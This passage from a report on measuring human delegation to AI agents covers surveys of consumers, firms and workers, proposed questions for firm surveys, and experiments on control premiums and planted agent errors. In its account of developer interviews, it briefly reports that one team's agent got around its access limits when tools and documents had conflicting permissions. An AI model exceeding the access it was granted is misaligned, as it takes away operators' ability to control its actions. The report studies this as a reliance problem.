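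These ratios compare amounts of money, not willingness to give an agent permission, so they don't justify halving Accenture's 9%. But the reasons for the bias still apply. Someone who says yes to a pollster doesn't risk losing a fare or having to argue with a shop about a refund. They also have to guess what the agent would be like, and probably imagine one that works. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) found that the size of the bias depends partly on how familiar people are with the task, and letting software spend their money is unfamiliar to almost everyone.

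One common remedy is to count only the answers that people are sure of. In YouGov's survey with Visa, this would reduce the share likely to let AI make purchases from 42% to the roughly 12% who were "very likely" to do so. Hypothetical permission can also commit people to very little. In Conjointly's survey, half of the Australians would let an agent do at least one task unsupervised, but only 26% would consider using a personal agent at all, so about a quarter gave permission to an agent they had not said they would consider using.

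People can also be laxer in practice than they say. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 35 participants set standing rules that allowed an agent's action, forbade it, or required the agent to ask first. The "ask" rules later led to 199 requests for actions that overreached, and participants approved 133. A survey taken when they wrote the rules would have found them determined to keep control. Stated willingness can therefore be higher or lower than willingness in practice, so always adjusting it in the same direction won't correct it.

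Some of the error may come from people being unable to describe what they want. In an experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through their past choices than through written instructions. Many did not recognise which method worked better for them and delegated to the less accurate agent.

### Stakes and experience

In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adults what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Sixty-five percent said they definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on, 57% said the same about driving their family on the highway, and 55% about representing them in a legal dispute. People were most willing to let it negotiate the price of a major purchase and handle their calls and messages, which 28% would definitely or probably allow.

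Negotiating a major purchase came top, perhaps because people care more about whether they can still back out than about the sum involved. Haggling over a car commits nobody until someone signs, and the question did not say whether the AI could sign. The list can't test this explanation, because flying a plane and negotiating a price differ in many other ways. Several items also did not involve delegation. When an employer lets AI decide whom to hire, for example, the applicant has not delegated anything.

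Conjointly asked Australians about tasks that are more alike. Twenty-five percent would let an agent add items to a shopping list unsupervised, 17% would let it reserve a restaurant table, and 8% would let it book flights or holidays. People also protect things other than money. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted AI to do less.

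In YouGov's survey, willingness to delegate varied even more with people's experience of AI than with the task. Of people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. This gap could arise because people who are already willing to delegate are more likely to use AI, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people more willing or that willingness will rise as use spreads.

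YouGov's three results could arise even if using AI never changed anyone's willingness to let it negotiate. Suppose 280 of 1,000 people are willing before they have ever used AI, and nobody later changes their view. People who like the idea of AI are more likely to take it up, so 182 of the willing become daily users, compared with 168 of the 720 unwilling. Another 28 of the willing and 322 of the unwilling never use AI. Then 182 of the 350 daily users are willing (52%), as are 28 of the 350 non-users (8%). These invented numbers match YouGov's results for both groups, as well as its overall figure of 28%.

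Age could also account for part of the gap, if younger people both use AI more and worry less about it. In Conjointly's survey, 38% of Australians under 30 would consider using a personal agent, compared with 12% of those over 55.

Wheeler and colleagues got somewhat closer to the effect of experience by asking whether people had used AI for the particular task. People who had used it wanted more automation, but only by 0.16 points on the five-point scale, after adjustment for trust in the agent, age, general AI use and other factors. The effect of experience could be larger than this, because using AI for a task may make people trust it more, and adjusting for trust would then remove part of the effect. It could also be smaller or absent, if people first try AI on the tasks they most want to be rid of.

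Experience with AI is also different from experience with agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who had all used ChatGPT, describes them as familiar with chatbots but not used to deciding how far to trust and control an AI that can send emails and write files on its own. Many of the daily AI users YouGov surveyed may be in the same position. To find out how using an agent affects people's willingness to let one act for them, researchers would have to give agents to randomly chosen people and question those people before and after they use them.

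### Making people choose between arrangements

A stated-choice experiment, also called a conjoint or discrete choice experiment, makes people trade off features such as a high spending limit, a full refund and the final say, whereas an ordinary survey question lets them ask for all of these at once. Each respondent sees two or more arrangements that differ in several features, picks one, then does the same with new combinations. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that people pick the arrangement they value most, so their repeated choices show how much each feature adds to an arrangement's value.

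For an agent that books flights, the features might be price limit, refundability and approval. Suppose the analysis of many choices gives

value = 0.8 (if refundable) + 0.5 (if the agent asks first) − 0.4 × (spending limit ÷ €100).

An agent that can spend €300 on refundable tickets without asking has a value of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. One that can spend €100 on non-refundable tickets but asks first has a value of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Say that booking without an agent has a value of 0.3. In the standard model, the share of people who choose an option is

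exp(value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all options,

which gives 21% for the first agent, 35% for the second and 43% for doing without. The ratios between the weights are often more useful than the shares. Since 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, people would accept a limit €200 higher in exchange for refundable tickets.

Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) used the method in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, a study at SAP, which sells business software and AI agents. They asked 107 people who use AI at work to choose between pairs of mock screens from an agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks, and collected 1,139 choices. People were 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen with detailed information about the agent's reasoning, data sources and next steps than one with a plain loading indicator. A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22 points. A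 button to stop or pause the agent added only 5 points, and that effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

Earlier in the same project, 22 people ranked human control as the most important principle for agents, and 86% of them put the ability to intervene or override among its top criteria. People said they wanted a way to stop the agent when asked directly, but when they had to choose between screens, they preferred to see what it was doing, possibly in part because a stop button has little appeal on a static screen where nothing goes wrong. The study also gave people no option to work without the agent, so it shows which screen they prefer, not whether they would delegate the loading.

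*Preference Is Not Permission*, by Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), comes closer to the conditions of a purchase. It uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations that people judge one at a time. Fifteen raters played shoppers with given histories and decided whether an agent should not buy an item, confirm first or buy automatically. The researchers started from a case where every condition was favourable and then changed one, such as whether the shopper could return the item, how close the price was to her limit, or whether the product information resolved her main concern.

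Even in the favourable case, only 26 of 63 answers were "buy automatically", and 33 were "confirm first". Raters agreed with each other only a little better than chance, and they agreed most on reversibility and least on price and fit. A model fitted to some of a rater's own answers predicted the rest correctly 55% to 93% of the time, compared with 30% to 68% for a model fitted to the other raters' answers. People seem to have fairly consistent limits that differ from person to person, and a population average hides those differences.

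The raters were role-playing, and two of them co-wrote the study, though excluding those two did not change the main patterns. The sample was too small to show how common a view is. The raters allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50%) than for clothes (25%), whereas people in Accenture's much larger sample were least willing to let an agent handle travel.

### Where people draw the line

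The best defence of willingness surveys is that they can rank tasks correctly even if their percentages are wrong. Conjointly asked the same people about all ten tasks, with the same condition attached, so a general tendency to say yes too easily would raise every figure and could leave the ranking intact. The ranking also fits other survey findings. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that many people are happy for agents to compare products, and some for agents to fill a shopping cart, but the vast majority stop short of payment. The few who would go further mostly have in mind purchases that are routine, cheap or governed by strict preset rules.

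A low figure is also more informative than a high one, because saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing. If only 7% to 11% say they would let an agent buy without asking, there is probably not much hidden demand for such agents. These figures are not a firm upper limit on reliance, because people who insist on being asked may still approve almost anything.

Surveys can also show which protections people want, but the results again depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov and Visa offered likely users a list of safeguards, 67% said they would use human review for transactions above a certain amount. Wheeler and colleagues let people describe in their own words how they wanted the AI to do each task. One person asked it to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve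 or override. Some people may have taken that right for granted, and others may want it only when reminded of it. A pollster can tell these groups apart by asking the open question first and showing the list afterwards.

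## Asking firms and employees

When someone lets an agent book her flight, the same person gives permission, decides whether to check the booking, and pays for any mistake. An organisation divides these roles among several people. Suppose a retailer has an agent that refunds customers. The head of operations allowed it to refund up to 50 euros without asking, and an engineer entered that limit in the software. Service staff see only the cases the agent passes to them, and the accounts department finds the errors. A pollster who contacts the company will reach one person, who may never have heard of the agent.

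The Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US research organisation, warns that specialised software can contain AI without its users realising, so surveys may count too few of them. Surveys of firms can also overstate adoption, because one answer covers everyone who works there. A company of 40,000 people can count as an adopter because one department is running a pilot. An employee's habits are weaker evidence of reliance than a consumer's, because permissions and company policy settle much of it in advance. For example, even a careful clerk can't stop a refund that an agent has permission to issue overnight.

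### The Census Bureau's new wording

The main official source on AI in American firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From autumn 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions" instead.

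Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the adoption rate rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, then to 17.3% in November under the new question. The new wording probably accounts for more than six of the last 7.3 points. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, and at that pace two months would add about 0.65 points.

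The Bureau had good reasons for the change. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the company's lead economist quotes the Bureau's summary of interviews with respondents. Some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring or accounting. (Ramp publishes a competing estimate from its data on business spending, which put AI adoption at 46.6% in December 2025.)

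The new question has a drawback for measuring reliance, because it counts trivial uses along with consequential ones. The old question missed an agent that paid suppliers, but it was also meant to exclude trivial uses such as drafting emails. Ramp's economist argues that back-office work is where AI is already changing tasks, and finance and customer service do involve many consequential actions. But a firm that lets AI issue refunds now gives the same answer as one that asks a chatbot for slogans.

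Researchers also cannot repair the break in the series by scaling up the old figures. Allen found that the change raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so a single correction for the whole economy would be wrong for both. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it meant adoption could no longer be tracked from 2023. The rate has moved little under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December to May.

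### Why 18% of firms is 32% of employment

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. In the weighted figure, a bank with 40,000 staff counts ten thousand times as much as a bakery with four.

Weighting matters this much because most American firms are small, most employees work for large ones, and large firms use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with the Bureau's rates of AI use for the two largest groups. The rates for the two smaller groups are assumptions, chosen to fit the Bureau's overall result.

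| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17.5% (assumed) |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 28% (assumed) |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

Multiplying each group's rate by its share of firms gives

(0.95 × 17.5) + (0.026 × 28) + (0.015 × 32) + (0.009 × 37) ≈ 18%,

and multiplying by its share of employment gives

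(0.266 × 17.5) + (0.076 × 28) + (0.097 × 32) + (0.562 × 37) ≈ 31%.

The largest firms add a third of a point to the first total and about 21 points to the second.

The employment-weighted figure of 32% is the share of employees whose employer uses AI somewhere, not the share who use AI themselves or the share of work that AI does. If a bank has 40,000 employees and only its marketing department uses AI, all 40,000 still count. Weighting by employment also doesn't measure how much is at stake, since a trading firm with 30 staff can let an agent move more money than a supermarket chain would.

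### Tasks handed over, but no question about agents

Along with the new wording, the Census Bureau fielded its second AI supplement, a longer set of questions, until February 2026. None of these questions is about AI agents. The questionnaire, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), mentions "virtual agents" only in its examples of AI, next to voice recognition. It has no question on what AI has authority to do, who approves its actions or how often anyone reverses them.

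The Bureau asked firms whether, in the past six months, they had used AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee", to supplement an employee's task, or to introduce a new one. It then asked firms that chose the first answer whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks.

Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms using AI used it only to supplement employees' tasks. At most 34% could therefore have handed a task over to AI, or about 6% of all firms if 18% use AI. Among the firms that did hand tasks over, 71% did so for a small number, so at most roughly 2% of all firms handed over a moderate or large number.

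These figures put an upper limit on one kind of substitution but are a poor guide to delegation. A program that reads invoices and types the totals into a ledger takes over an employee's task without deciding anything. An agent that issues refunds alongside service staff may well count as a supplement to their work, and one that rebooks stranded passengers overnight may count as doing a new task, because nobody did it before. Even the firm with the most consequential agent could therefore respond truthfully without reporting that AI replaces employees' tasks. The answer "a small number" is also hard to interpret, because a single task, such as approving loans, can include many consequential decisions.

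The supplement also lists 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of these functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). The list shows where firms use AI but not what the AI does there. "Finance and accounting", for example, covers both summarising a tax rule and releasing a payment.

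The Bureau has a chance to add better questions. It plans to repeat the supplement and move three questions on AI into the main survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of the official notice. The three questions cover the use of generative AI and its effects on the total number of employees and on new employees. The summary includes no question about agents.

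### What executives and workers report

Allen compared the Census figure with results from two other surveys from late 2025. Executives answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In the Real-Time Population Survey, individuals report their own use of generative AI.

| Survey | Who answers | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | A business | Firms | 18% use AI |
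| The same, weighted | A business | Employment | 32% at firms using AI |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Employment | 78% at firms using AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Labour force | 41% use generative AI at work |

Allen thinks that differences in samples and in the unit counted are the largest cause of the gaps. The employment-weighted Census figure, published a month after Allen's note, suggests otherwise for the gap between the Bureau's firms and the executives. Weighting raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%. Even for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, Bonney and colleagues found employment-weighted rates of only 60% to 70%.

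Allen's other explanations must therefore account for more of the gap. For years, firms in the Census survey were asked about producing goods and services, so they may still leave out minor uses. Executives may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. Admitted ignorance can't explain much of the gap. About 10% to 11% of the Census respondents answered "do not know", so even if all of their firms used AI, the unweighted rate would reach only about 29%.

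However, some respondents seem not to know about AI use at their firms, even though they don't say so. The Bureau also asked whether a firm's employees used AI in their work, and firms with 41% of all employment said yes. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of the labour force said they used generative AI at work. If both surveys covered the same people, the two figures could be right only if everybody at those firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey also covers people who don't work for a business, such as government staff, but that is unlikely to fully explain the mismatch. Many people probably use AI at firms whose respondent said that nobody did.

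Workers know what they do themselves, so they are a better source on their habits than firms are. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 50% used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% a few times a week or more, and 13% daily.

Gallup has kept its categories the same, which makes the trend more informative than any single figure. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reports that 45% of respondents used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily in August 2025. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) puts those figures at 52% and 15% by the second quarter of 2026. Daily use grew by half, while use at least a few times a year grew by about a sixth, so AI is becoming routine for more of the people who have tried it.

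Routine use is a weak sign of reliance, since an employee who only has AI polish emails can be a daily user. Gallup's closest category to agents is automation, which 16% of AI users named in the second quarter, or about 8% of all employees. Automation could mean anything from a formula that sorts a spreadsheet to an agent with access to the payroll. Some employees also know little about their employer's systems, with one in five unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI at all.

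Naming tasks can help workers give more exact answers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) looked up the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation in a government database, then asked which ones the worker regularly did and which ones generative AI had helped with. A payroll clerk would see payroll tasks instead of a general question about AI. "Helped with" covers everything from giving advice to doing the whole job, but the method could measure delegation if the researchers also asked who carried out each task and who checked it.

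### Pilots and live use

Consultancies and trade publishers ask firms about agents, and their results depend heavily on what counts as deployment. KPMG reports that 62% of the executives it surveyed were deploying AI agents, up from 53%. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, which had 1,719 responses from 97 countries, far fewer had reached what it calls the scaling phase. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. The share scaling agents in at least one function must be at least 12% and could be much higher, so these figures are not directly comparable with KPMG's 62%. The wording of the question still matters, because a firm with a single trial could truthfully say it was deploying agents but could hardly claim to be scaling them.

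Some pollsters count pilots and full use together. PYMNTS (2026) classes both as "active deployment", so its figure would not change if firms moved from piloting to full use.

The size of a firm makes this worse. Suppose that every team in the economy has a 1% chance of trying out an agent. A firm with three teams then has a 3% chance of containing at least one trial, and a firm with 100 teams has a chance of

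1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The large firm would look more enthusiastic than other firms, even though its teams are no more enthusiastic than theirs. Weighting by employment would then magnify the difference, although it is the right way to estimate how many people work at adopting firms.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) separates experiments from live use more clearly, though it covers AI in general. Of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. That share is a poor guide to how much a firm depends on those systems. A firm that ran one small experiment and kept it would score 100%, while a bank with 30 live systems and 70 abandoned trials would miss the threshold.

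KPMG, McKinsey and Deloitte all advise companies on AI, and PYMNTS covers the payments industry. Executives' answers can also be unstable. In August 2025, 98.3% of the chief product officers PYMNTS surveyed refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, but by November only 63.3% did. PYMNTS attributes the change to newfound trust. A 35-point fall in three months could also mean that the sample had changed or that people had begun to understand "meaningful autonomy" differently. Either way, the question measures stated willingness, which executives can express long before their companies give agents any autonomy.

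### Steps before a person steps in

Developers know more than executives about what their agents can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Each survey respondent described one system and chose its stage from a list. "In active production" meant that its intended users had it in a live environment, and "pilot" meant a release to a controlled group. Most firm surveys lack this distinction, although Pan and colleagues then combined the two stages into one group of 86 "deployed" systems.

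Pan and colleagues also asked how many steps a system can carry out before it needs input from its user. Sixty of the 86 respondents answered. Forty-seven percent chose "four or fewer", and another 21% chose "ten or fewer". They conclude that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and that teams deliberately limit autonomy to keep their systems reliable.

The interviews support the second half of that conclusion. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the order of tasks in advance. One agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Teams that used more open-ended planning could also limit the damage, and one let its agent explore freely only in a test environment.

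The 68% figure is harder to interpret. A system that looks up three documents, answers a question and then waits for another question requires user input after a few steps, but nobody has to approve anything. The questionnaire also did not define a step or include a question about its consequences. An agent limited to four steps could open an account, read the balance, transfer the money and close the session.

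The number is also imprecise and dated. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample came from agent-building events, an online course and professional networks. Respondents answered about the system they knew best or the one closest to production. All the answers date from July to October 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

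The interview findings about permissions are more useful for judging reliance. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's systems and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams had agents work in isolated copies of their systems, and one of the three merged code only after software had verified it. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

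All of these companies would answer yes to "Do you use AI agents?", but a read-only agent can't make a payment or delete a file, even if it runs many steps with little human oversight. Its users may still rely on its advice, and it can mishandle the data it reads, which is often sensitive. Of the deployed systems with an answer on this point, 69% retrieved confidential data.

### Questions for a firm survey

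A firm survey would do better to ask about one system at a time, as Pan and colleagues did. The firm could list its agents by business function, and the researcher could pick one at random, so that firms don't always describe their showpiece. The person responsible for that system would then answer questions such as these:

1. **Actions.** In the past 30 days, which of these did the system do itself: send messages outside the firm, change or delete records, make payments or refunds, change someone's access, none of these?
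2. **Stage.** Was it in live use, in a pilot with a limited group, or in a test environment? About what share of the firm's work of this kind went through it?
3. **Sign-off.** Who approved these actions before they took effect: an employee each time, an employee only above a limit, or nobody? What is the job title of the person who can change that rule?
4. **Limit.** What is the largest payment, or the largest number of records, that it can handle without approval? Does the software enforce this limit, or does it exist only as written policy?
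5. **Reversals.** How many of these actions did it complete in the past 30 days? How many did someone check afterwards, and how many did the firm reverse or correct?

Respondents can copy most of the answers on sign-off and limits from the system's settings, which are more reliable than memory. It matters whether software enforces a limit, because an agent can exceed one that is only written in a policy handbook.

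Questions about reversals need the most care, because the number of reversals depends on how many actions staff check. Suppose an agent pays 1,850 invoices without approval in a month. Staff check 100 of the payments at random, find two errors, and reverse those two payments. The error rate is about 2%, so about 37 of the 1,850 payments were probably wrong. Dividing the two reversals by all 1,850 payments would give a rate of only 0.1%. A firm that checks nothing will report no reversals, so a survey that doesn't ask for the number of checks would rank the least careful firms as having the best agents.

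Companies may refuse to share such details with a consultancy or a university. Pan and colleagues had trouble recruiting because firms treat their agents as proprietary. The Census Bureau is better placed, because the law requires it to keep answers confidential and use them only for statistics. About 117,000 businesses responded during its last AI supplement. If 2% of them had a live agent that took consequential actions, that would be about 2,340 firms, enough to compare industries and approval rules.

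A sample of that size would not remove the false positives that inflate counts of rare behaviour, but asking what each system does and what limits it has would catch many of them. A response rate of around 10% is harder to correct for, because firms that have handed consequential work to agents may be more or less willing than others to respond.

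## Experiments that make people choose whether to hand over a decision

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report, and even an accurate answer does not show whether someone was right to rely on an agent. In an experiment, researchers can watch people decide and can know in advance whether the AI is right. Depending on the design, participants take or ignore advice, choose who makes a decision, or check work that contains a known mistake.

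### Weight of advice

In a typical advice-taking study, a participant estimates a quantity, sees advice from a person or a computer, and gives a final estimate. Researchers then calculate how far the advice moved her:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

If a participant first says 100, the advice is 200 and her final answer is 150, the weight she gave the advice is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The measure is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate, so it leaves out people who already agreed. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half of the participants copied the advice and the other half ignored it.

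*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT, another with a fellow participant, and a control group with nobody. People in the first two groups named a non-binding amount before the conversation and a final amount afterwards. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money, which a survey of how much they valued the advice would not have shown.

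The weight-of-advice formula does not work for an agent that acts, because the person never gives a final estimate. Suppose a traveller would have chosen a €200 flight and her agent buys one for €260. If researchers treat the purchase as her final answer, the weight of advice is 60 ÷ 60 = 1. It would be 1 for everyone who let the agent pay, including those who compared ten other flights before approving. Many people would also have no initial estimate, since one reason to use an agent is to avoid the search.

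### The price of keeping control

Researchers who study delegation let people choose who decides and pay them according to the result. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) did this for a negotiation among several people, who could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for them. The delegate produced the largest gains, but only 19% of participants preferred it, while 44% preferred the adviser. The study attributes this preference to a "control premium", meaning people accept lower gains to keep control.

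Some participants explained their choice that way, and one wrote "I still have full control". But another wrote "I don't trust AI bots", which expresses doubt about the AI's ability or motives. Someone who expects the delegate to lose her money will refuse to delegate even if she doesn't care about control. A single choice between keeping and delegating a decision can't distinguish these reasons.

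A list of prices tells the researcher more, because it measures how strongly someone prefers to decide for herself. In a hypothetical example, a participant earns €10 if a forecast is correct. Her own forecasts are right 60% of the time and the agent's 75%, so handing over the decision raises her expected earnings from €6 to €7.50. The researcher asks whether she would hand it over at each of several prices. He then picks one of those prices at random and carries out the choice she made for it, so exaggerating her preference could only get her a result she doesn't want.

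| Terms for handing over | Choice that earns most | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| She pays €2 | Keep | Keep |
| She pays €1 | Hand over | Keep |
| No payment | Hand over | Keep |
| She receives €1 | Hand over | Keep |
| She receives €2 | Hand over | Hand over |

Someone who cared only about expected earnings would pay any fee below €1.50 to hand over the decision. This participant hands it over only if she is paid at least some amount between €1 and €2, say €1.50. She is therefore giving up about €3 to keep the decision.

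That amount still includes her mistakes about her own ability. If she believes her forecasts are right 80% of the time, she expects to lose 50 cents by using the agent. Her €1.50 then consists of 50 cents to cover that expected loss and €1 for control itself. The other €2 of the €3 comes from overconfidence. Telling her how often she and the agent are each right might remove that part, but it would not change how much she enjoys deciding. Her attitude to risk could also matter, because a 60% chance and a 75% chance of winning are different gambles.

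Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of control from beliefs and risk. In their experiment, one person could keep a decision or hand it to another person. She stated the least effort, and therefore the lowest chance of success, that she would require from the other person before handing it over. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between the gamble in which she decides and the one in which the other person does. Later she put a money value on each gamble with no decision rights attached. Most participants valued the gamble they had required from the other person more highly, and the difference measured how much they had been willing to sacrifice for control.

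The other decision-maker in that experiment was a person, but researchers have since used price lists with software. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied what people earned for ceding control to an algorithm whose accuracy they could measure. Telling participants how well it performed made them more willing to rely on it, at least on some of the terms offered. The same researchers then compared an AI with a human agent in two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting, reported in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025). People delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

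This is good evidence that people who refuse to use an agent don't necessarily distrust AI. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found a similar preference in two experiments with 5,639 people, who delegated a real moral decision to AI more often than to another person. Earlier research had suggested that people prefer humans to make moral decisions. The findings may conflict partly because asking people whether machines should make such decisions is different from giving them one to delegate.

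Some experiments also measure people's beliefs about the agent directly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 296 people gave an AI agent information about their tastes so that it could choose between lotteries for them. Each person also made the same choices herself, so the researchers had a correct answer for every question even though the task was a matter of taste. The participants then guessed how many of their choices each version of the agent would predict, and were paid for accurate guesses. Researchers can use such guesses to tell whether someone who picks the worse agent has misjudged it or prefers it for some other reason.

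A price for control doesn't measure what people do after they hand over a decision. Two people may both delegate a payment for a €1 reward, but one may read every line of the receipt while the other never opens it. The price also comes from a formal choice that people rarely face. In ordinary software, they switch between doing a task themselves and delegating it. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded this behavior in *Delegating or Doing?*, using a website-management program. They gave 50 of their 73 students an AI assistant that could create, read, change and delete records. They let half of those 50 use it as they liked and told the other half to use it as much as possible.

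Students did not delegate deletions significantly less than safer operations. This result is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 16 tasks involved deleting anything, and the students deleted a practice record that nobody needed. People may still hesitate to let an agent delete their own files. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, which fits the individual limits that Shimizu and colleagues found among their role-playing shoppers.

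### Appropriate reliance

None of these measures shows whether people delegate at the right times. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people rely on an AI that is right and override one that is wrong. Combining the agent's result with the person's response gives four outcomes:

| | Person relies on the agent | Person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
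| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Lee and See call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". A traveller over-relies on an agent if she lets it book the wrong date, and under-relies on it if she cancels a correct booking and makes a worse one herself.

The top-left cell includes both people who checked the agent's work and people who approved it without looking. Researchers can tell the two groups apart only by seeing what each does when the agent is wrong, which is why they plant errors.

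The table also leaves out whether the agent had permission. A count of right and wrong results would treat an accurate email as a success even if the user never wanted it sent. *Assistant or Actor?* investigates this by having 20 students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on tasks that differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. One of its research questions is whether dissatisfied users object to mistakes or to the agent exceeding its authority.

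### Planted errors in payments and bookings

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest test of this kind with everyday tasks. In it, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

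The researchers used plans that the language model GPT-3.5 had itself produced, choosing three tasks for which its plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. Before the agent started, they asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

The table shows results for the 127 people who could not edit the plans. "Without intervention" refers to those who also could not change the agent's actions, and "with intervention" to those who could.

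| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention | Correct result with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay credit card debt | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 23% |

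These people trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time. He and colleagues count trust as "calibrated" if someone trusts a correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. The average score for all 248 participants was 0.50, which is what someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

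However, a flawed plan did not always lead to a wrong result. The credit card payment succeeded in 78% of cases without any help, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, although the study counts them as wrong. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and 94% of the trips came out wrong without intervention. Anyone who reports how often people catch an agent's errors therefore has to say whether an error means a bad plan or a bad result.

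The Japan task is also the best evidence on reliance, because it shows what people did as well as what they believed. Participants who could inspect and change every action still ended up with the wrong trip 77% of the time. Being able to intervene prevented fewer than one failure in five. People were generally willing to intervene, since 114 of the 124 people in the whole study who could do so changed at least one of the agent's actions.

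The currency exchange task is weaker evidence of how carefully people checked. The agent could perform only one action per step, but the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one of them. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got a correct result. Some of the others may have read the plan closely and seen both transactions, but forgotten the one-action limit.

Intervention also did harm. The plan for setting alarms was already correct, and among people who could not change individual actions, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. A study that planted errors in every task would have missed this harm from under-reliance.

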